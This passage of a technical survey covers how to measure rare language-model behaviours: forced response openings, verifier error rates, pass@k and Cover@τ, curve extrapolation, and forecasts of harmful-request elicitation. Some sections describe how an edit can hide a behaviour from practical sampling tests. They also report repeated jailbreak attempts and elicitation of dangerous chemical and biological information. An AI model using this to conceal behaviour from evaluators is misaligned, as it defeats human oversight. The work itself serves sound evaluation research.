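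| Word supplied after the blank line | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Question:" also replaced by "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

After training on the edited data, "Chicken" became about as effective as "Okay". When Wang and colleagues supplied it on a factoring problem, the model trained on the original data made up a puzzle about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the edited data factored the expression. The latter model still used "chicken" for the bird or the food in ordinary sentences.

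Removing "okay" from the data instead lowered the probability that the model would write "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the selection needed from 2.7 bits to 21. An experimenter would need about six million responses that had already reached the blank line to have a 95% chance of seeing "Okay" at least once, and so would conclude from an ordinary sampling test that the model never reasons after this opening. Yet when Wang and colleagues supplied "Okay", the model reasoned and solved 38.3% of the problems, more than the model trained on the original data.

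Starting with "Okay," already improved accuracy before mid-training, which may be why its effect survived. Removing the word from the later data made the model very unlikely to write it, but did not erase what the model had learned to write after it. Giving the word a new use did erase this. A model that started with "Okay," then tended to write an unrelated question and answer, and its score fell to 0.2%.

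Sampling would still have detected reasoning after the first edit. The model's score without a supplied opening went up, and it began more of its responses as solutions, often with "To". Sampling would have missed one opening that leads to reasoning, but the model had others. If a behavior followed only one opening, the same edit could hide it from any practical sampling test.

The released Olmo-3-7B is a similar case without any retraining. It has a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of writing "Okay" immediately after the prompt, with no period or blank line. On average, 541 other tokens were more likely, so the top-p 0.95 setting would almost always have ruled it out, and none of 2,000 sampled responses began that way. When Wang and colleagues forced this opening, the model solved 74.9% of the problems.

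### When supplied tokens stop testing the base model

The rate that a sampling test measures is an average over all the ways a response can begin:

p(B | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(B | x, c), summed over openings c

Here p(c | x) is the probability of opening c after prompt x, and p(B | x, c) is the probability of behavior B after that opening. Suppose a model shows B 75% of the time after one opening and never after any other, and that opening has a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. B then occurs in about one in 100,000 samples, so a test with 1,024 samples would miss it 99% of the time. The test would miss B just as often in a second model that usually produced the opening but showed B afterward so rarely that its overall rate was the same. The two models would need very different amounts of training, because the first only has to learn to begin its responses differently.

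A sampling test measures a behavior under one prompt and with the openings the model tends to choose. Supplying a different opening can reveal behavior that the test misses, but the supplied tokens can also provide part of the solution. In the extreme case, a researcher could supply a complete solution and leave the base model only to copy out the final answer.

One way to judge whether a result still reflects the base model is to ask how much information the added tokens carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two tokens can carry at most 33 bits, and if they are the same for every problem, they cannot contain the solution to any particular one. A fixed opening therefore works much like a change to the prompt, and the reasoning that follows is still the base model's. The roughly 250 tokens that Qwen3's trained model contributed to each response differed for every problem and could easily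 have carried key steps of the solution, so that experiment tests a combination of two models.

It also matters whether the researcher needed a trained model to find the opening. Wang and colleagues searched with only the base model and a few training problems. The "Alright" in the Qwen3-4B experiment came from the trained model, so that test shows the base model can make use of the word, but not that anyone would have found it without training a model first.

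Supplied openings are riskier in tests for refusals, where Wang and colleagues found that they also change which requests a model declines. If the opening is "I'm sorry", a verifier that looks for apologies would count the response as a refusal whatever the model wrote next. A fair test would exclude the supplied words from scoring and use the same opening on harmless requests. It would also report the probability of the opening and the refusal rates with and without it, to show how much of the behavior depended on the supplied words.

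## How do errors in the verifier bias the result?

A verifier that treats every apology as a refusal will make mistakes even when the model writes its own opening words. It may accept a response that doesn't show the behavior (a false positive) or reject one that does (a false negative). A verifier accurate enough to score single attempts can still give badly wrong results in a test with hundreds of samples per prompt.

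### How repeated sampling magnifies false positives

Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a response without the behavior, and b the probability that it rejects a response with the behavior. If the behavior's true per-sample rate is p, the verifier accepts a share q of all responses:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If p is the probability that a response shows the behavior and q is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, a test that looks for at least one accepted response in n samples measures 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ rather than 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a model never shows the behavior and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance of at least one accepted response in 256 samples is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%, so the test will usually report a behavior the model never shows. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-positive rate below about 1 in 5,000.

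A verifier that wrongly accepts about 1% of responses lacking a behavior is little help in finding that behavior when it exists but is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a million samples would contain about 100 real instances, and the verifier would also accept about 10,000 other responses. Only about 1% of the accepted responses would be real instances.

On a benchmark, a verifier's false positives can have a negligible effect on pass@1 but greatly inflate pass@k when k is large. Suppose a model solves half of the problems in 50% of its attempts and never solves the rest. Its true pass@1 is 25%, and with a 1% false-positive rate the measured value would be about 26%. Its true pass@256 is 50%, but the measured value would be 96%.

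For a single problem, drawing more samples doesn't change the expected share of accepted responses that are wrong. But *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that across a set of problems, newly solved problems become less trustworthy as the number of samples per problem grows. A problem that yields its first accepted response only after many attempts is probably one the model rarely or never solves, so that response is more likely to be wrong.

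Rao and colleagues tested this with up to eight responses per math problem from Qwen3-8B and a verifier that compared final answers. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 300 accepted responses without knowing how many attempts each problem had needed. They judged 28% to be false positives when one of the first two attempts was accepted and the other rejected. The figure was 35% when the first accepted response came at the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came between the fifth and the eighth. Many of the errors that Rao and colleagues describe are correct final answers with unsound reasoning. Two judge models read a larger sample from the same three groups and reported only a quarter to a half as many false positives as the mathematicians.

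### Unit tests and the limits of resampling

Researchers had already found this problem in programming, where unit tests often check too few cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, as the verifier, then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests to find the wrong ones. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted. For each model, this share also grew with the number of attempts, because the model solved the easy tasks early and kept sampling on the hard ones.

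A user who resamples until a program passes therefore faces a ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives it for a single problem. In the notation used here, the accuracy of accepted responses cannot exceed

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

which gives the 1% in the example above. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weak model's ceiling, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues also assumed that returning a wrong program could cost more than a correct one is worth. When it cost four times as much, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even if sampling was free.

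These limits apply to someone who has to trust the verifier. A researcher testing for a behavior can read the accepted responses afterward, so extra samples can still reveal real instances.

Running an unreliable verifier several times and taking a majority vote may not help, because voting makes an error permanent if the verifier makes it more than half the time. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the verifier accepts many of the wrong answers more than half the time, so voting raises the false-positive rate from about 47% to 60%. If the verifier's verdicts on correct answers never vary, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the verifier accepts every correct answer with a probability of 60%, voting also removes its random rejections of correct answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

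Stricter tests also produce errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that passed a weak set of tests but failed an extended one. Only 45 to 63% were definitely wrong, depending on the model family. Studies that treat every failure on extended tests as proof that the program is wrong, such as that of Stroebl and colleagues, may therefore overcount false positives.

### Guessing and Cover@τ

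Even a correct answer key can give a misleading result if the model can guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 values. Their starting model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 samples per problem. For any given problem, a program picking one of the 30 values at random would have a more than 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. If the test is meant to detect reasoning, successes from guessing are false positives.

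Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that requires some reliability. Cover@τ is the share of problems that the model solves with a per-sample rate of at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with pᵢ ≥ τ) / (number of problems)

Here pᵢ is the model's success rate on problem i. Two models with the same pass@1 of 50% can have different Cover@0.8 scores. A model that solves every problem half the time scores zero, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50%.

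Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ

The weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ is the derivative of pass@k for one problem, so integrating it from 0 to p gives that problem's pass@k. Averaging over problems gives the identity. At k = 1, all thresholds count equally. At k = 256, thresholds below 1% carry 92% of the weight, so pass@256 mostly depends on whether success rates exceed very small thresholds. A verifier with a 1% false-positive rate cannot reliably measure rates that low.

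The table shows results for the starting model and two versions trained with reinforcement learning. The KL-Cov method limits how quickly training narrows the model's outputs. The OMEGA figures are averages over five math tasks whose test problems differ systematically from the training problems.

| Model | Integration, Cover@0.2 | Integration, Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, Cover@0.2 | OMEGA, Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
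| Starting model | 55.7% | 39.7% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 48.7% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 62.0% | 56.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Both trained models lead at both thresholds, but this isn't evidence of expansion, because sharpening could also produce this lead. For example, training that raised the success rate on a problem from 10% to 90% would move that problem past both thresholds. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also not a base model.

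With a threshold τ of 2.5%, Cover@τ would still count random guessing among 30 values as a solution, because such guessing succeeds 3.3% of the time. A threshold of 20% excludes these guesses, but it also excludes real behavior that appears in one sample out of ten. Cover@τ therefore measures reliability well but cannot show whether a rare success is genuine.

### Requiring correct reasoning

Another way to exclude lucky guesses is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure called CoT-Pass@K. It uses the standard pass@k estimator but counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that precedes the answer, are correct.

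One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR training. The ordinary pass@k curves met or crossed, as in earlier studies, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Some of the base model's correct answers were lucky. On a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, it wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced its center, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

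The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve most problems within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

The AIME result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that read each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that it accepted at least once, in a majority of readings, or every time. If a single reading accepted 20% of flawed solutions and errors were independent across readings, all three would accept only 0.8%. But a model that reads the same text three times is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the rate could stay close to 20%. Even different models share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provide only about two independent votes.

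Wen and colleagues also checked difficult cases by hand and found that in every case at least one of the three rules gave the right verdict. This is a weak test, because a case passes even if the other two rules are wrong. Their published examples are mostly flawed solutions by the base model, so they give little evidence of how often the judge rejects sound solutions or accepts flawed ones by the trained model.

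A later audit, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), casts more doubt on the judge. It kept the original prompt and the three readings but inserted errors separately into the reasoning and the final answers. Errors in the reasoning barely changed how often the judges accepted a solution. The verdicts depended mainly on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and the original judge also accepted most wrong answers. In another experiment, a larger token budget changed pass@64 by more than 50 percentage points, but CoT-Pass@64 and pass@64 remained identical throughout, so checking the reasoning did not affect the score.

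The judge lowered the base model's AIME scores by rejecting some solutions. These may mostly have been solutions whose answers did not follow from the text, which were plausibly lucky guesses. False positives cannot easily explain the trained model's lead at large k, because they would also give the base model more chances to pass. False negatives could explain some of the lead if the judge is more likely to reject the base model's sound solutions, for example because they skip steps. Ruling this out would require measuring the judge's false-negative rate on each model separately.

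Hand checks give mixed evidence on how common lucky guesses are. Yue and colleagues found sound base-model solutions to most of the hard problems they examined. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues graded 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K solutions whose answers had been accepted, and over 90% had valid reasoning. The mathematicians in Rao and colleagues' study found many more errors, but they graded a different model on different problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that general models reached correct AIME answers through flawed reasoning more often than specialized math models did. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the base models' catch-up on AIME, but the existing evidence doesn't show how much.

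### Correct responses that fail the check

Random false negatives do less harm than systematic ones. If a verifier misses half of all real instances at random, the experimenter needs about twice as many samples to find one. But if the verifier rejects a particular format and the base model always uses that format, no number of samples will reveal the behavior.

Math checkers often reject correct answers. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key says "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong math answer but reject 7 to 14% of correct ones on average, and 42 to 65% on general-science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Another audit tested four configurations of common checkers on rewritten but equivalent answers, and the share accepted ranged from 54% to 95%.

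Unit tests can also give wrong results. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 programming problems from the CodeContests benchmark. For 35 of the problems, at least one of these solutions failed the tests, in some cases because the tests accepted only one output when several were valid. In SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program.

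"Large Language Monkeys" also reports a GSM8K problem with a wrong answer key. It was the only problem in the paper's sample for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced the key's answer in 10,000 attempts, while the weaker 8-billion-parameter model produced it at least three times. Here the verifier error gave the weaker model higher coverage.

False negatives and false positives can together make the pass@k curves of two equally able models cross. Suppose both models solve half of the problems 40% of the time and never solve the rest. The checker rejects half of the base model's correct answers because of their format, but accepts all of the trained model's. The base model's wrong answers vary and match the answer key by chance 1% of the time, while the trained model repeats the same wrong answer, which never matches. Measured pass@1 would be about 11% for the base model and 20% for the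 trained model, while measured pass@256 would be about 96% and 50%. Training would seem to have nearly doubled accuracy and nearly halved coverage, though it changed neither.

### When the behavior is a refusal or an honest answer

Tests for refusals and honesty have no answer key, so the verifier is usually a phrase list or a judge model. A refusal is also much easier to produce by accident than a correct answer to a math problem. If a model responds to a dangerous request with unrelated text, a judge that checks only for harmlessness will accept the response. Base models often produce such text, so they could score well on harmlessness without ever declining a request.

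A phrase list makes errors in both directions. It would count "I'm sorry you're having trouble, here is how to do it" as a refusal. It would also count a fictional scene where one character turns another down, which a base model might write if it treats the request as the start of a story. If the list contained only the stock phrases of trained assistants, it would miss "Absolutely not" or "You'd get somebody killed". Because a base model words its refusals in more ways than a trained one, such a list is likely to understate how often the base model refuses.

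A judge model can recognize more wordings, but it can also accept responses with no content. Gupta and Joshi describe judges of reasoning that accepted a response consisting only of a colon. Across a set of such empty responses and generic openings, the average false-positive rate was 81% for Llama-3-70B and 6% for OpenAI's o1. These judges were checking answers against a reference, so the rates may not carry over to judges of refusals, but they are still a reason to test a judge on the empty and broken responses that base models produce.

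Honesty is harder to verify because it depends on facts outside the response. "I don't know" is honest only if the model doesn't know, and a refusal is honest only if the stated reason is the true one. A model that said "I don't know" at random in 2% of its responses would say it at least once in 256 samples on 99% of the questions it can't answer. Even if the verifier correctly classified all of these responses as admissions of ignorance, the test would be wrong to call the model honest. The test would also need questions the model can answer, to check whether it says "I don't know" less often on those.

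### Measuring and correcting the errors

The relation between the true rate and the accepted share can be solved for p:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a verifier accepts 3% of responses, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the corrected rate is about 2.5%. To estimate these error rates, people have to label a sample of responses by hand, preferably without knowing the verifier's verdict or which model wrote them. The sample has to be fairly large, because even ten false positives among 1,000 responses without the behavior are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which would put the corrected rate between about 1.5% and 3.2%.

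The formula also assumes that error rates are the same for all prompts and models, but they often differ. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. Researchers should therefore label responses from the base model and the trained model separately, and include both easy and hard prompts.

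For very rare behavior, the correction is impractical. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier accepts about 1.01% of samples, compared with 1% if the behavior never occurred. Distinguishing the two reliably would take about four million samples, even if the researcher knew the false-positive rate exactly.

Reading every accepted response takes much less work. In 256 samples on each of 100 prompts, this verifier would accept about 260 responses, few enough for one person to read, and two or three of them would be real successes. The researcher can then put the number of confirmed successes for each prompt into the usual pass@k estimator.

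An audit of accepted responses does not find instances of the behavior that the verifier missed, so people also have to read a random sample of the rejected responses. If a sample of 1,000 contains no real instance, the rate among all rejected responses could still be as high as 0.3%. The audit can show that a behavior is present, but it gives only a loose upper limit on how common it is.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, used two cheaper checks on image generators that also work for text. In one, they scored images against the wrong prompts, so any pass had to be a mistake. One verifier accepted 1 of 3,200 mismatched pairs. At that rate, 256 samples would include at least one false success 7.7% of the time. In a math test, scoring each response against another problem's answer key would estimate how often guesses succeed.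 This method doesn't measure errors on nearly right responses, which a verifier is more likely to accept.

Their other check requires at least two accepted samples before counting a prompt as solved. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 3,200, this reduces the chance of a false success in 256 samples from 7.7% to 0.3%. At a rate of 1%, the chance falls only from 92% to 73%, so researchers still need to read the responses when the verifier is a crude phrase list.

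## Can a pass@k curve be extended beyond the samples drawn?

Even with a perfect verifier, a test that draws n samples per prompt measures pass@k only for k up to n. Researchers often want to know pass@k for larger k, because a base model that trails its trained version at 256 samples might catch up at 10,000, and a larger test might find a refusal where a smaller one found none. Several methods extend the curve beyond n. Their forecasts can be good, but they depend on prompts where the behavior is very rare, and the samples contain the least information about those prompts.

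### Why average failure falls slowly

For one prompt with per-sample success rate p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.1, every 22 further samples divide it by about ten. But prompts differ in their success rates, and as k grows, the prompts with the lowest rates come to account for most of the average chance of failure.

The simplest case is a set of prompts with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average failure is then

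∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

or 10% after 9 samples, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many samples. If every prompt had a rate of 50% instead, ten samples would already bring failure down to 0.1%. In the evenly spread set, the prompts that remain unsolved after 999 samples have an average rate of about 1 in 1,000, because sampling has removed the easier ones.

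For large k, 1/(k + 1) is close to k⁻¹, which is a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version. If the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like C · pᵇ⁻¹, average failure at large k is approximately

C · Γ(b) · k⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this pattern of rates near zero. The evenly spread set has b = 1. A smaller b means more prompts near zero and a flatter curve. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a similar model to published curves and found exponents of around 0.35. At that value, ten times as many samples reduce failure by a factor of only 2.2.

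The curves came from Brown and colleagues, who drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that included several base models. Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On the CodeContests programming problems, Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, while all eight Pythia models stayed at zero. Brown and colleagues described most of the curves with the formula

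coverage ≈ exp(a · kᵇ)

where a and b are fitted constants. The formula fitted some curves poorly, most obviously on a benchmark of formal proofs. For the Pythia models on CodeContests, there was no rising curve to fit.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that failure fell exponentially on individual problems while the average followed a power law. They also explained an exception, which came from a test of repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. The attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct eventually succeeded on every prompt. Because no group of prompts had a per-attempt success rate near zero, average failure fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people build benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty. A set of prompts for testing refusals might have a quite different spread, so there is no reason to assume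 it would produce the same kind of curve.

The shape of a curve also isn't enough to identify its cause. Levi could fit the same data by assuming that repeated attempts become less and less independent. That assumption is unlikely to be literally true of ordinary sampling, where a program draws each response separately from the same distribution, but the curves alone don't rule it out.

### Three ways to fit the curve

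The most common method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, fits a straight line and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues found that such lines often forecast pass rates above 100%. It is easy to see how. If pass@10 is 20% and pass@100 is 40%, the line doubles with every tenfold increase in k and reaches 160% at k = 10,000. (Brown and colleagues' formula avoids this, since it stays below 100% whenever a is negative.)

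The regression also assumes that errors are independent and equal in size. But the estimates for different k all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the errors also vary in size. A more basic problem is that the power law may only hold at large k. For example, if a benchmark's average failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, the first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A straight line through the points for k = 1 and k = 10 on a log-log plot would forecast 0.055% failure at k = 10,000, but the true rate is 1.6%.

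A second approach models the rates themselves, usually with a beta distribution. This flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 has two parameters, α and β, and includes the evenly spread case (α = β = 1). Near zero its density behaves like pᵅ⁻¹, so α corresponds to b. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted prompts into bins by observed success rate, then chose the distribution that best matched the number of prompts in each bin. On synthetic data, this method recovered the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the regression's error. Schaeffer and colleagues did not use it to forecast pass@k. Kazdan and colleagues did, and its forecasts were consistently too low at large k, which they attribute to the bins.

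Their own method drops the bins and fits the counts directly. If rates follow a beta distribution, the probability of s successes in m samples on a random prompt is

C(m, s) · B(s + α, m − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and forecasts average failure as

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

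With α = β = 1, this is again 1/(k + 1). Unlike a fit to observed rates, it treats zero successes in 10 samples as much weaker evidence of a low rate than zero in 1,000.

Kazdan and colleagues combine the fit with adaptive sampling. Each new sample goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts, so easy prompts soon stop receiving samples. Measuring their success rates more precisely would add little, because prompts with rates of 25% and 75% are both practically certain to succeed within 1,000 samples.

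They compared forecasts for k between 10 and 1,000 with results from 10,000 samples per prompt, using programming problems, math problems and harmful requests. Their method came closest to the measured curves, with a mean squared error less than a tenth of the other methods' for some models. In a synthetic test with 64 prompts, evenly spread rates and 256 samples in total, its forecasts of pass@1000 were typically off by 0.2 percentage points. The binned method was off by about 17 points when it divided the samples equally.

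That synthetic test favors the fitted model because evenly spread rates follow a beta distribution, exactly the shape it assumes. The results on real benchmarks are better evidence, though Kazdan and colleagues could not easily tell how much of the improvement there came from adaptive sampling and how much from the better fit. Adaptive sampling helps most when a few hard prompts are mixed with many easy ones. It hardly helps when most prompts are hard, as is likely when searching for behavior that a base model rarely shows.

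The forecast can have large errors if success rates across prompts do not follow a beta distribution. No beta distribution places a share of the prompts at exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. In one of Kazdan and colleagues' examples, half of the prompts have a success rate of 30% and the other half can never succeed, so the true curve levels off at 50%. With few samples, the fit cannot distinguish impossible prompts from hard ones, and the forecast is too high. Verifier errors can also raise the forecast, because occasional false positives make impossible prompts look merely hard. More samples improve the estimates of α and β but cannot correct the distribution's shape, so the forecast may settle on a wrong value.

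### What n samples leave open

Without an assumed shape for the distribution of success rates across prompts, success counts can leave pass@k undetermined beyond the number of samples drawn. Suppose that success rates in one set of prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in another set half the prompts have a rate of 21.1% and half have a rate of 78.9%. With three samples per prompt, both sets would show no successes on a quarter of the prompts, one on a quarter, two on a quarter and three on a quarter. Three samples on each of even a billion prompts therefore could not distinguish the sets. After 30 samples per prompt, however, 3.2% of the first set would remain unsolved, compared with 0.04% of the second.

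Singh and Singh proved that this problem is general. The counts from n samples per prompt determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Average failure after k samples depends on the averages up to pᵏ. For k = 2, for example, it is

1 − 2 · average(p) + average(p²)

With n samples per prompt, researchers can measure pass@k directly up to k = n. Beyond that, two distributions of per-prompt success rates can have the same averages for the first n powers of the rate but different values of pass@k. Testing more prompts makes the estimates of those averages more precise, but estimating the averages of higher powers requires more samples per prompt. Adaptive sampling does not by itself remove the problem.

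A pass@k curve can sometimes be extended beyond the n samples drawn per prompt. For example, if n is at least 2 and an unlimited number of prompts all show either 0 or n successes, every prompt's success rate must be 0 or 1, so the curve is flat for all k.

To see how much the gap matters, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 samples per problem for two Llama 3 Instruct models. They computed what a researcher could conclude from 16 or 64 samples per problem, assuming enough similar problems to know the distribution of counts exactly. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 samples.

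| Benchmark and model | Reference from 10,000 samples | Compatible with 16 samples | Compatible with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

At 16 samples, the highest compatible failure rate was 1.5 times the lowest for CodeContests and over 2,600 times the lowest for the larger model on MATH. The narrow ranges at 64 samples require exact knowledge of the counts, which a benchmark with 130 problems is far from providing.

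The width of the range is also difficult to predict from the hard problems alone. In a synthetic example from Singh and Singh, changing only the rates of the easy problems made the relative width at 16 samples vary by a factor of 28. GSM8K was favorable because only one problem had a rate below 20%. That problem's rate was 13 in 10,000, far enough from the rest for the counts to isolate it.

The same problem defeated the beta-binomial fit. Using the distribution of counts from 64 samples, the fit forecast that 0.001% of GSM8K problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 samples, about 200 times below the reference value of 0.21%. A smooth curve that matches many easy problems leaves almost no room for a single very hard one. On MATH the forecasts were much better, at 8.7% against 6.6% for the smaller model and 4.3% against 3.0% for the larger. (These reference values differ slightly from the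 table because Singh and Singh smoothed the observed rates.)

This doesn't contradict Kazdan and colleagues' good results. They measured errors in pass@k, and by that measure the GSM8K forecast is off by only 0.2 percentage points. That is accurate enough for estimating coverage, but not for estimating how many prompts the model will still fail on.

### A bound from the prompts with no success

One simple bound needs only the share f of prompts that show no success in n samples. For any k larger than n, average failure satisfies

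f^(k/n) ≤ average failure at k ≤ f

If 20% of prompts show no success in 100 samples, the expected share with none in 1,000 is between 0.2¹⁰ (about one in ten million) and 0.2. Let X be a prompt's chance of showing no success in 100 samples, so that X averages 0.2 over all prompts. The prompt's chance of showing none in 1,000 is then X¹⁰. Since X is at most 1, X¹⁰ is never larger than X, so its average is at most 0.2. By Jensen's inequality, its average is also at least 0.2¹⁰.

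Failure can stay at 20% if a fifth of the prompts never succeed and the rest always do, or fall to one in ten million if every prompt has the same success rate of about 1.6%. The full set of counts would usually rule out such extremes, since a prompt with 60 successes in 100 samples clearly doesn't have a success rate of 1.6%. The bound doesn't use these counts, so it is wide but easy to compute.

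A limited number of prompts leaves f uncertain. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen prompts show no success, a 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 13% to 29%. Singh and Singh use the lower end of this interval for the lower limit and the upper end for the upper limit, which puts the failure rate at 1,000 samples between about one in a billion and 29%.

The bound is more informative when a behavior never appears. If none of 100 random prompts shows a refusal in 100 samples, f is at least 96.4% with the same confidence. The failure rate at 1,000 samples is then at least 69%, so at most 31% of prompts of this kind would show a refusal within 1,000 samples. With 1,000 prompts instead of 100, this limit drops to 3.6%. A finding that a behavior is absent can therefore be extended somewhat beyond the samples drawn. The bound can't show that a behavior will eventually appear, because it always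 allows prompts without a success to stay that way.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers face a related problem when they release a model, except that the number of different queries grows rather than the number of samples per query. They can test the model on perhaps a thousand queries, but users will send billions, and some may bring out behavior that never appeared in testing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that even OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution when events are rare enough.

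Jones and colleagues forecast the highest per-sample rate (which they call the elicitation probability) among a large number of queries from the highest rates in a small test. They first convert each rate p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small rates. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −ln p for the worst query by a constant. Suppose one query in 100 has a rate above 0.034% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1.8%. These rates correspond to −ln p of 8 and 4, so the constant is 2. The forecast for one query in 10,000 is therefore a −ln p of 2, or a rate of 13.5%, and for one in 100,000 it is a −ln p of 1, or a rate of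 37%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that for many distributions, the distribution of the largest of many draws approaches one of three standard forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight in the tail. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel by analogy with how language models improve with more training, which is a reason to try it but doesn't prove that it applies.

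The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest rate at which any of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would produce the behavior. In most of these tests, the behavior was one fixed sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the forecasts within a factor of ten were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment that estimated rates by repeated sampling and accepted any response with the relevant keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

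The method can fail if the line bends or if the test lacks the kind of query that matters most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes both cases. The forecast is too low if scores in the tail grow faster than the line, and too high if they grow more slowly. It is also too low if the test lacks an important kind of query. If one query in 5,000 uses an unusual trick that works well, a test with 500 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 queries would contain about 20. When the test misses the trick, its highest scores come from ordinary queries, and no method of extending those scores can reveal the trick.

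These failures also occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from actual users and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' own tests forecast to at most 1,000 times as many queries, and always drew the queries behind the forecast and those used to check it from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that forecasts about it become accurate. That may help a developer, but it is no use for testing a base model, because the training changes the model.

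Measuring small rates directly avoids part of the extrapolation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling, which draws responses from a modified model that shows the behavior more often. Each response that shows the behavior counts in proportion to

P(y | x) / Q(y | x)

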